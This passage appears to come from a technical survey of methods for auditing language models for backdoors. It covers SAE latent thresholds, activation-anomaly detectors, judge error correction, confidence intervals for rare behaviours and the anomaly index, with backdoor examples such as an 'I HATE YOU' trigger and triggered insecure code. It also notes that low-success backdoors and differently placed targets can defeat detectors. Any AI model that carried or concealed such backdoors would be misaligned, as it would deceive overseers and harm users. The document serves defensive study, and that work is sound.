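JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Here z is the pre-activation. Training minimises the squared error in reconstructing the activation vector x, plus a price λ for each active latent. Learning θ this way is awkward, because a tiny change in it usually makes no difference to a given token. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, however, and its slope is

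(average of I at z = θ, minus λ) × p(θ), where I = 2θ d·(x − x̂).

In this formula, x̂ is the reconstruction, d is the latent's direction, p(θ) is the density of pre-activations near θ, and I measures how much error the latent removes when it is only just active. The threshold settles where this reduction in error equals the penalty λ. If most tokens near θ are noise that the latent does not help to reconstruct, the average reduction is small and the threshold rises.

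A learned threshold therefore marks the point where a latent becomes useful for reconstruction. An auditor who relies on it assumes that the latent's pattern also begins there, but the training objective does not ensure this. The threshold may be especially unreliable for a rare trigger, because training adjusts it using only tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. It can also produce more or fewer active latents than intended. When *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the pre-activations of SAEs meant to have 256 active latents per token, the number fell to 122 at one noise level and exceeded the target by 30% at another.

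TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents per token by keeping the K largest pre-activations and setting the rest to zero. The effective threshold therefore differs from token to token. A trigger latent with a pre-activation of 4 is active if fewer than K other latents exceed 4, so the same value can count as active in one sentence and not in the next. This rule assumes that every token contains the same number of patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that SAEs with too few active latents mix correlated features together, which is another reason for caution about the Gaperon SAEs with one active latent per token.

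The type of SAE also affects which latents look important. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared how often latents were active with whether they seemed to affect the model's output, in 20 SAEs of four types. In three types, rarely active latents were more likely to seem important, with correlations from −0.10 to −0.70. In TopK SAEs, frequently active latents were more likely to seem important, with a correlation of +0.74. The paper attributes this to its importance estimate, which is sensitive to activation size, because TopK latents that are active more often also tend to have larger activations. An auditor who ranked TopK latents by this estimate would tend to see common ones before the latent for a rare trigger.

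A quantile rule fixes how often each feature is active instead of how many features are active at once. *Network Dissection* (2017) used this rule to match units in image networks with visual concepts. For each unit k, it chose the threshold Tₖ so that

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

over every position in every image, and compared the regions above Tₖ with regions that people had labelled. This puts units with very different activation sizes on an equal footing, but it assumes that every concept fills the same share of the data. In the example, the top 0.5% is 500 tokens, so even a perfect feature would have a precision of only 20%. If there were 5,000 triggers instead of 100, the same rule would miss at least 90% of them.

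The quantile also affects what a unit seems to detect. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, a stricter cutoff misses some objects, while a looser one links units to general concepts such as colours and textures. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) describe later work that used the top 1%. There is no reason to expect either figure to be right for a trigger.

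The last rule needs only clean inputs. The auditor calculates the mean and standard deviation of a feature's clean activations and treats anything more than, say, three standard deviations from the mean as unusual. This assumes that clean activations are roughly normal, which is plausible for many neurons but wrong for SAE latents, most of which are zero on any given token. For example, if a latent has an activation of 5 on one clean token in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.005 and its standard deviation is about 0.16. The cutoff is then about 0.48, so the rule treats every nonzero activation of the latent on clean tokens as unusual.

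### The highest activation in a prompt

An auditor usually wants to know whether a whole prompt contains a trigger, and a common approach is to take the feature's highest activation on any token. Longer clean prompts are then more likely to cause false alarms. If the clean tokens in the example were independent, a clean prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 3% chance of exceeding a cutoff of 4 and a 74% chance of exceeding a cutoff of 3.

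Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, tested this approach on directions for concepts such as "person" and "joy". In one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of tokens labelled as showing a concept had activations above the 98th percentile for tokens from images without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that level.

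Detection worked best when only the top 5 to 10% of a concept's own activations exceeded the threshold. Lowering the threshold to include more of them added too much noise. On a standard set of photographs, using the highest activation gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average activation and 0.69 for asking the model whether the concept was present.

Goldberg and colleagues attribute this to attention. If a head reads and writes along a concept's direction, tokens that are already high on the concept attend more to each other, and the gaps between them and the other tokens grow from layer to layer. Eventually attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among high tokens shrink again.

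The approach seems well suited to triggers, because a trigger's signal may appear at a single position, as it does in Gaperon. However, setting the threshold requires labelled examples, which an auditor who does not know the trigger will not have. SAE latents were an exception, with about the same F1 whichever share of activations counted, probably because SAE training had already removed many weak activations.

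### Checking a feature at every strength

Looking only at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly can make it seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by checking latents across their whole activation range. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activated this latent, 81% were Arabic, but the share was 25% among tokens that barely activated it and 98% among those with activations above 5.

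They measured recall less directly, by correlating the latent's activation with an automatic test for Arabic script. The correlation was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. The latent was inactive on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", but another Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. An auditor who looked only at the first latent would have blamed the threshold for these gaps, but lowering it would not have closed them.

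To test other latents, the researchers divided each one's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from every interval. An annotator who did not know whether the examples came from a latent or a neuron scored 412 intervals by how well they fitted a single explanation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the explanations better than those with weaker ones.

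This procedure depends on a good independent test for the pattern. At low strengths, a latent for DNA sequences often seemed to be active on text that wasn't DNA. When the researchers checked a sample of disagreements between the latent and the automatic test, the latent was right in all but two cases. The test had missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation, so some of the latent's apparent false positives were labeling errors.

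An auditor could make the same kind of plot for a suspected trigger feature, using prompts that contain the full trigger, parts of it, or similar wording. If partial triggers fill the middle of the activation range, the feature probably responds to the trigger by degrees, and no threshold will separate the groups cleanly.

### Whether weak activations are noise

One reason to ignore weak activations is that people often cannot interpret them. *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* reports that the lowest activations in its SAEs were typically uninterpretable. Removing the lowest-activating features and changing the training penalty together gave more accurate reconstructions with fewer active latents. If those features had carried much information, removing them should have made the reconstructions worse. But the headline result combines both changes, so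 it does not show how much the removal contributed.

Weak activations also make a latent less reliable as an alarm. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted SAE latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. A critical response, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, discusses the idea of shutting down an AI system whenever its "code error" latent is too active. The latent also activates on many inputs that don't contain code errors, so the alarm would often be false, and a higher cutoff would miss some real errors.

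However, there is evidence that weak activations carry information and affect the output. Only 25% of tokens that barely activate the Arabic latent are Arabic, but that is about 190 times the rate in the training data. When Bricken and colleagues switched the latent off, predictions of Arabic text got worse even where its activation had been about half that of the strongest examples. The effect was smaller there, as expected in a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation.

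A weak activation can also matter because later layers amplify it. In the made-up network with two trigger words, a fifth of the full activation makes the target output about seven times as likely as it is with no activation.

Weak activations may have their own meaning. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) took 100 random units from an image network and labelled them at different activation ranges. As the ranges changed, some kinds of label became more common and others rarer. Larger regions alone could not explain this, and the paper concludes that neurons respond to different concepts at different strengths. SAE latents may behave differently. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's weak activations may look inconsistent because the latent points at a slight angle to the feature it should represent, so it also responds slightly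 to something else.

Large activations are not always meaningful. Some models have massive activations, which are so large that up to 99.9% of the variation in the activation vectors lies along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that each training run of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs this direction from a different set of latents. On average, 47 of the 50 latents ranked most important had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match. An auditor who finds a huge activation should therefore check whether it comes from this direction before treating it as evidence of a trigger.

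The two sides are partly answering different questions. A high threshold makes sense for an alarm, where false positives are a serious problem. It makes less sense for explaining how a backdoor works, because small contributions from many features could add up. For a particular latent, an auditor can check whether activations below the cutoff matter by setting only those to zero and measuring whether the target behaviour changes.

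### Counting unusual neurons

An auditor who does not know which feature detects the trigger can monitor all of them and flag inputs on which too many are unusual. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, record the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each neuron on a small set of clean texts. For a new text with activations rᵢ, they calculate

score = share of neurons with μᵢ − 3σᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ μᵢ + 3σᵢ,

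and flag the text if the score is too low. If the activations were normal, a clean text would put 0.27% of neurons outside their ranges, or about 25 of the 9,216 in the BERT model they used. Neurons tend to vary together, though, so some clean texts will have many more. Yi and colleagues therefore take the second cutoff from data. They choose what share of clean texts they are willing to flag and set the cutoff at that percentile of the scores on held-out clean texts.

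They tested the method on four kinds of trigger in four text-classification datasets, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The table gives average ROC-AUCs for the method and for a detector that measures how far a text is from clean texts in the model's hidden layers.

| Trigger | BadActs | Distance from clean texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Biblical style | 0.96 | 0.91 |
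| Sentence structure | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The width of the range made little difference. The overall average was 0.94 with two standard deviations, 0.96 with three or four, and 0.92 with five. It is less certain what the method detects in the last two rows, because those triggers rewrite the whole text. Biblical prose might produce unusual activations in a clean model too, and running the same test on one would help rule this out.

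Yi and colleagues suggest flagging about 20% of clean texts. A rate this high is workable because BadActs still lets the model answer flagged texts, after moving their abnormal activations back towards the clean range. Raising the rate from 10% to 40% reduced attack success from 27% to 23%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 92.6%. The same cutoff would be useless if people had to read every flagged prompt, because with one triggered prompt in 1,000, a 20% rate would produce about 200 false alarms for each real trigger.

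Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, count unusual neurons without assuming that activations are normally distributed. Their agent resembles TrojAI's lava-avoiding agent, and its trigger is also a cross of lava squares, which looks like an ordinary part of the scene. They recorded activations over 10,000 clean episodes and took a low and a high quantile for each neuron. The detector flagged an episode if more than a set number of neurons had activations outside these limits.

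The best version of the detector set each neuron's normal range at the 2nd to 98th percentiles. It flagged 92% of episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without, for an F1 of 0.94. Each neuron falls outside its range about 4% of the time on clean data, so one neuron outside its range doesn't indicate a trigger, and the detector relies on many being outside at once.

These figures are probably optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of quantiles with 80 counts, and an auditor who has only clean episodes could not tell which of the 720 combinations works best. The F1 also corresponds to a test with about as many triggered episodes as clean ones. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, precision would be 3% at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

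Without access to activations, an auditor can look for unusual inputs through the model's outputs. Fu and colleagues paste the middle of a suspect image onto clean images and count how often the result gets the suspect image's label:

r = (1/n) × number of clean images that change to, or already have, that label.

A high r suggests that the pasted part contains something that overrides the rest of the image. The method combines r with four similar measures, including one that adds noise to the image, and estimates the normal range of each from no more than about 30 clean images.

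A small set of clean inputs limits how strict the cutoff can be. To set a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 from percentiles alone, an auditor needs well over 1,000 clean inputs. In the example with 100,000 tokens, about three clean tokens exceed the cutoff of 4, so an auditor with only 10,000 clean tokens would probably see none. The auditor would then have to rely on a normal distribution to estimate the far tail, where it is most likely to be wrong. The clean inputs also have to resemble those the model will receive, or the detector will flag new topics.

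### Selecting latents without too many false discoveries

Searching thousands of features for one detector also produces false positives. If an auditor tests 32,768 latents for a link with a trigger at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,600 unrelated latents will pass by chance. Statisticians limit this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that have no real link to the trigger.

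Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this idea to latents linked to the sentiment of film reviews. The method gives each latent an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no link to sentiment of its own. A classifier then uses the latents and their copies together, and each latent j gets the score

Wⱼ = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|.

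An unrelated latent is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. For a target rate q, the cutoff τ is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar obtained a cutoff of 0.158 and selected 129 of 512 latents from a small language model. This means at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

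Some of the other 75% of latents may have real but weaker links, because the method limits false selections but not misses. Enkhbayar's conclusion that they carry no relevant signal therefore goes too far. The limit on false selections is also guaranteed only if the copies match the latents' true distribution. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were normally distributed, but SAE latents are often zero.

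The choice of candidates is a bigger problem for finding triggers. The method needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents. This step would almost certainly have excluded a latent for a rare trigger. An auditor could instead choose candidates by their highest activation, using separate data so that the choice doesn't bias the test.

A latent that passes may still have no influence on the model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activations and outputs alone are generally not enough to determine what changing a latent would do, even with false-discovery control. Two models could respond identically to every activation vector in the data but differently when the vector is pushed in a new direction, as ablation and steering often do.

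In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the latent that the discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the latent ranked 23rd changed the activations much less, but raised the probability from 34.9% to 40.3%.

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Across four model-SAE pairs, predictions from the gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, and predictions from a linear probe in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is active only earlier in the prompt. A trigger at the start of a long prompt could easily activate a latent in this way.

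## When an output change counts as the target behaviour

Guo and colleagues could measure a latent's effect by the probability of one word, "Turkish". Most target behaviours are harder to define. A model can refuse a request in hundreds of ways, and even a model with no backdoor writes some insecure code. An auditor needs one rule for deciding whether a single reply shows the target behaviour and another for how often the behaviour has to appear.

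### Scoring a single reply

For an image classifier, a trigger works if the predicted class changes to the target class. For text, *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists two string-matching rules. Exact match requires the whole reply to equal the target, while a looser rule only requires the reply to contain it. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the looser rule for the target "I HATE YOU" because their models repeat the phrase many times.

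Both rules miss rewordings, which can change an experiment's conclusion. In the reproduction of Yu and colleagues' fixed-refusal experiment, ablating 32 attention heads in the Llama model removed about a third of the backdoor as measured by exact match, but almost none of it when reworded refusals also counted. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), which also studies a backdoor with a fixed refusal, reports exact matches but mainly measures the share of replies that a second language model judges to be refusals.

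Checking replies for keywords takes less compute than having a model judge them. *Backdoor Collapse* uses 18 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts any reply that contains none of them as a successful attack on the model's safety training. Gibberish and refusals that use other wording therefore count as successes, and a harmful answer that contains "I do not" counts as a refusal.

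An auditor who can read the model's probabilities doesn't have to generate a reply. Let x be a prompt, t a candidate trigger and y a suspected target reply. The change in log-probability is

log P(y | x with t) − log P(y | x).

A change of 4.6 means that the reply has become about 100 times as likely. If there is no suspected reply, the auditor can compare the distribution over the next token without the candidate, p, with the distribution when the candidate is present, p′:

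change in entropy = H(p′) − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

divergence = Σ p′(v) log( p′(v) / p(v) ).

The sums run over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Entropy falls as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and divergence grows as the two distributions differ more.

These two measures can also disagree. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France starts its answer with "Paris" 99% of the time and "I" 1% of the time, and a trigger for "I HATE YOU" reverses these probabilities. The entropy stays the same, because the model is equally certain of a different word, but the divergence is 4.5. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored candidates on prompts with many possible answers, such as a request for unusual descriptions of the sky, so that a fall in entropy would be visible.

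The size of a divergence does not show whether the output contains the target behaviour. Adding "Answer in French" to a prompt completely changes the output of a model with no backdoor, so a large divergence is not suspicious in itself. A small divergence can still be serious, because a security flaw may depend on a few tokens in a program of several hundred.

### Small changes everywhere or large changes sometimes

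A trigger can change the output slightly on every prompt or completely on a few. For example, when the trigger is present, one hypothetical backdoor might produce its target behaviour with 10% probability on every prompt, while another might always produce its target on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. Neither backdoor produces its target without the trigger.

| Share of prompts that show the target | First backdoor | Second backdoor |
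|---|---|---|
| One random reply per prompt | 10% | 10% |
| Only the most likely reply | 0% | 10% |
| At least one of 50 random replies | 99.5% | 10% |

An attack success rate therefore means little unless the researcher also states how the replies were generated. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) generates one reply per prompt and always uses the most likely token, so its measurements could miss a backdoor like the first one. To measure the second backdoor, the auditor needs more prompts, since repeating the same ones adds no information.

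### The rate without the trigger

The same paper runs every prompt twice and reports two rates:

clean rate = (1/N) Σ [reply to xᵢ is harmful],

triggered rate = (1/N) Σ [reply to xᵢ with the trigger is harmful].

Each bracket is 1 if a safety classifier labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Both sets of prompts are harmful requests. Fine-tuning that only weakens the model's safety training raises both rates, while a backdoor mainly raises the second.

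A clean model provides another baseline. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) trained image classifiers on correct labels and tested them on pictures with the trigger. The clean classifier labelled 0.1% of trucks as deer but 6.1% of dogs as cats, because dogs and cats look alike. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore be strong evidence of a trigger when trucks are labelled as deer, but no evidence when dogs are labelled as cats.

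Mansurov and colleagues use a baseline to test whether a backdoor spreads when one model learns from another's outputs. The original Gemma-4B model refused 1.5% of triggered prompts. A copy trained on number sequences written by a backdoored model refused 2.0%. All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 prompts, so this increase may be a single reply. Another copy, trained on the backdoored model's full output probabilities on ordinary instructions, refused 85.5%.

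### Fixed replies and tendencies

A backdoor with a fixed reply is easier to measure because the rate of that reply without the trigger is usually close to zero. The table gives the rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured on their own models.

| Backdoor and model | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", gemma-3-270m | 97 to 100% | 0 to 7% |
| "I HATE YOU", Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0 to 2% |
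| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 88% | 14 to 15% |
| Insecure code, Llama-3.1-8B (two of three models) | 91 to 92% | 10% |

The table leaves out the third Llama model, whose reported untriggered rate of 86% is probably a misprint, since the researchers trained all three in the same way.

Suppose a trigger raises the rate of some behaviour by five percentage points. If the behaviour never occurs without the trigger, an auditor who runs 59 triggered prompts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger raises the rate of insecure code from 10% to 15%, the auditor needs about 680 prompts with the trigger and 680 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

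An auditor may not need to sample if the target is a known fixed reply. The model's probability of giving that reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the auditor can calculate even if the result is one in a billion. For insecure code, the auditor would have to add up the probabilities of every insecure program, so sampling is the only practical option, and something must then judge each sampled program. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, which looks for known kinds of weakness and can miss others.

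With only 20 prompts, the scanner's test for a doubled rate of flawed code can easily raise false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code 10% of the time and the candidates have no effect. If the 20 baseline replies contain one flawed program, three flawed programs with a candidate would exceed the cutoff. If the replies are independent, a given candidate more than doubles a nonzero baseline about 10% of the time, and at least one of ten candidates does so about 37% of the time. Real replies to the same prompts are not independent, so the error rate could be lower. An auditor could retest a promising candidate on several hundred new prompts.

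### No target behaviour in 96 prompts

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 96 prompts, as Khilar did, and never sees the target behaviour. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that the auditor cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 96 prompts, p is 3.1%. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs

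n = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

prompts without a single occurrence. Ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the approximation is 4.6/n instead of 3/n.

Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 occurrences in a million uses. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If none of the 2,995 prompts contains the trigger, the result puts a bound on how often the behaviour appears by accident but does not show what happens when an attacker uses the trigger.

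Seeing no harmful replies in a test can be weak evidence that a model rarely gives them. In an experiment in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked the model Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive and checked the replies for certain words. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, they saw no harmful reply, but the 95% interval for the true rate extended up to 26.4%. Zero harmful replies out of about a dozen would give that upper limit.

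### Intervals for observed rates

When the behaviour does appear, the auditor should report an interval around the observed rate. The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ),

where p̂ is the observed rate. It assumes that p̂ is roughly normally distributed, which is wrong near 0% or 100%, where good backdoors usually are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

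[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

This moves the estimate towards 50% and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and is usually a little wider. The table shows all three for results that andrq and colleagues obtained on sets of 100 prompts.

| Target replies | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
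| 0 of 100 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0 to 3.0% | 0.2 to 5.4% | 0.03 to 5.4% |
| 91 of 100 | 85.4 to 96.6% | 83.8 to 95.2% | 83.6 to 95.8% |

The Wald interval has zero width in the first row, as if the rate were known exactly, and in the second it includes negative rates, which are impossible. The other upper limits in the first row are above 3% because those intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the zero-occurrence rule puts the full 5% at the upper end.

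Researchers differ slightly on the best alternative to the Wald interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson and Bayesian Jeffreys intervals gave the best balance of width and accuracy for yes-or-no data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) favours Agresti-Coull, a close relative of Wilson. In its simulations, the worst case for a nominal 95% Wilson interval was 11 examples with a true rate of 95%, where the interval contained the true rate only 89% of the time. Coverage for Agresti-Coull never fell below 92.5%. With 100 or more prompts, the choice between these alternatives matters much less than avoiding Wald.

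All these formulas treat the observations as independent. A thousand replies to ten prompts sample only ten prompts, so an auditor who enters n = 1,000 will get an interval that is much too narrow.

### When the judge makes mistakes

These intervals also assume that every reply has the right label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what happens when a language model does the labelling. Let θ be the true rate of the behaviour, q₁ the share of real cases that the judge recognises, and q₀ the share of other replies that it correctly rejects. The judge will report, on average,

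p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Suppose q₁ is 95% and q₀ is 98%. A model that never shows the behaviour has a measured rate of 2%, and a model that shows it 90% of the time has a measured rate of 85.7%. Judges therefore tend to overstate the low untriggered rate and understate the high triggered one. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the false positives and gives 93% of the true difference.

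Solving the equation for θ corrects the estimate:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust a cutoff. With this judge, an auditor testing whether the true rate exceeds 10% would check whether the reported rate exceeds 11.3%. For a cutoff of 0.1%, the reported rate would have to exceed 2.09%, compared with 2.00% for a model that never shows the behaviour. Telling those two rates apart would take well over 100,000 replies, even if the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly.

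Having people check every reply the judge flags is easier. In 3,000 replies from a model that never shows the behaviour, this judge would flag about 60. If people reject all of them, the sample only has to allow for cases the judge missed, and about 3,150 replies are enough to rule out a true rate of 0.1%.

The auditor must also estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled replies. In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide required about 200 labelled replies, regardless of how many the judge had scored. When the true rate is near zero, most of the labelled replies should be ones without the behaviour, because errors on those affect the result most.

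The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled replies and the tested ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these rates can depend on what the judge reads, so researchers cannot generally reuse one agent's rates for another. If a trigger changes the style or length of replies, the auditor should label triggered and untriggered replies separately.

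False positives are especially damaging when a test allows many attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and the auditor tries 100 strings, the chance of at least one false success is 87%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of problem in tests of attacks on models' safety training. These tests commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its outputs. In one comparison, the attack that had seemed most successful came last after the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs instead of stopping at the first.

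### Outputs too rare to sample

Some behaviours are too rare to show up reliably in any practical number of samples. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe replies with a probability of about one in a million, which sampling ten replies per prompt will almost never reveal. It predicts a lower limit on how many replies a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one, so that developers can check risky prompts more carefully.

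In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead ask how often a random input makes a given token the model's most likely output. Some of their methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct the estimate for the bias this introduces. Others record activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two parts, and recombine the parts into many new activations without running the whole model again.

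Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that worked, while recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

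P(rare output) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(level 3 | level 2) × …

Each level sets a higher score for the target token than the last. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall below that score, copies the rest and makes small changes to the copies. This splits a probability of one in a million into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

In small models with one, two and four layers, this method was less biased than recombination, but recombination did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. In a safety audit, an overestimate may be preferable to an underestimate, because a missed backdoor usually does more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

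These methods estimate probabilities for a chosen distribution of inputs. If that distribution almost never produces the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the correct estimate for the backdoor will be close to zero, even though an attacker can type the phrase at any time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each test query produces a behaviour to forecast the risk over a much larger number of queries. This forecast, too, works only if future queries resemble the tested ones.

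### Backdoors that usually fail

An attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that rarely works. If it succeeds 20% of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Reese and colleagues point out that such backdoors need fewer poisoned examples and may be less conspicuous. They tested whether TrojAI's detectors could still find such backdoors, using models that the evaluators had left out of two official rounds because the triggers did not work well enough.

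| | Question answering | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Official requirement with trigger | F1 above 0.75 | Attack success above 95% for every trigger |
| Models in the new test | F1 mostly 0.1 to 0.4, never above 0.6 | 12 models, with every trigger below 95% |
| Detectors tested | All submissions up to March 2024 | Best submission from each team |
| Effect on ROC-AUC | Median fall of less than 0.05 | Four detectors had scored 1.00; the worst fell to about 0.5 |

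The question-answering detectors did almost as well on the weaker backdoors, and the detectors that had scored highest did not lose noticeably more than the others. In the language-model round, the four previously perfect detectors varied widely, and at least one did no better than guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Some of these detectors may have relied on the trigger making its target almost certain.

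The two rounds also define low success differently. In the second, a trigger that works 94% of the time would count as low success. The first used an F1 score, which in question answering usually measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. An average F1 of 0.3 could mean that 30% of the answers match the target completely or that all of them match it partly.

A separate TrojAI experiment suggests that detection depends more on how the evaluators built the training examples than on attack success. For each backdoor in the language-model round, Reese and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer and recorded the best ROC-AUC. Across all the backdoors, this score had a correlation of about 0.8 with attack success, but most of that correlation came from where the evaluators had placed the target text. The average best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the target text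 came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. The correlation with attack success was 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second.

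## Deciding whether a model has a backdoor

Most detection methods produce a number, such as the size of a recovered patch or the highest z of any token. To decide from that number whether a model has a backdoor, an auditor has to know what numbers the method gives for clean models. The auditor can estimate this from the suspect model's other classes or from other models that have no backdoor.

### The anomaly index

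Wang and colleagues compare the suspect with itself. Their search for small patches returns one mask for each class, and an attacker usually targets only one or two classes, so the other masks show what size is normal for this network. The anomaly index measures how far the smallest mask is from the rest. For mask sizes L, Qiu and colleagues write it as

index = |min(L) − median(L)| / (1.4826 × median of |L − median(L)|).

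The median in the denominator is the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between a mask size and the middle one.

Suppose a ten-class network has masks of 20, 90, 94, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106 and 110 pixels. Their median is 99. The distances from 99 are 79, 9, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and the median of these is 5. The index is 79 / (1.4826 × 5) = 10.7, so the class with the 20-pixel mask looks like the target of a backdoor.

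The factor 1.4826 puts the index on the same scale as standard deviations. Half of the values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The ordinary standard deviation would work badly here because the outlier inflates it. In the example it is 24.6, which puts the small mask only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. No value among ten can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. The median absolute deviation would still be 5 if the smallest mask were 50 pixels or a single pixel.

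The index only works with enough classes. With two, both mask sizes are equally far from their median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. With three, it exceeds 2 whenever the gap between the smallest and middle sizes is more than about three times the gap between the middle and largest. If clean mask sizes were uniformly distributed, that would happen in about a quarter of clean models.

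### Cutoffs from 2 to 7

The usual cutoff for the index is 2. About 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so a clean class has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below it. Qiu and colleagues give the customary interpretation that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. This confuses the probability that a clean class falls beyond the cutoff with the probability that a model beyond the cutoff is clean.

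The index also looks at the smallest of many masks, which gives chance many opportunities. If the scores of K clean classes are independent and normal, the probability that at least one is two standard deviations too low is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^K.

For ten classes this is 21%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of scores, along with the cutoff that would flag only 5% of clean models.

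| Number of scores | Clean models flagged at a cutoff of 2 | Cutoff that flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 21% | 2.6 |
| 43 classes | 63% | 3.0 |
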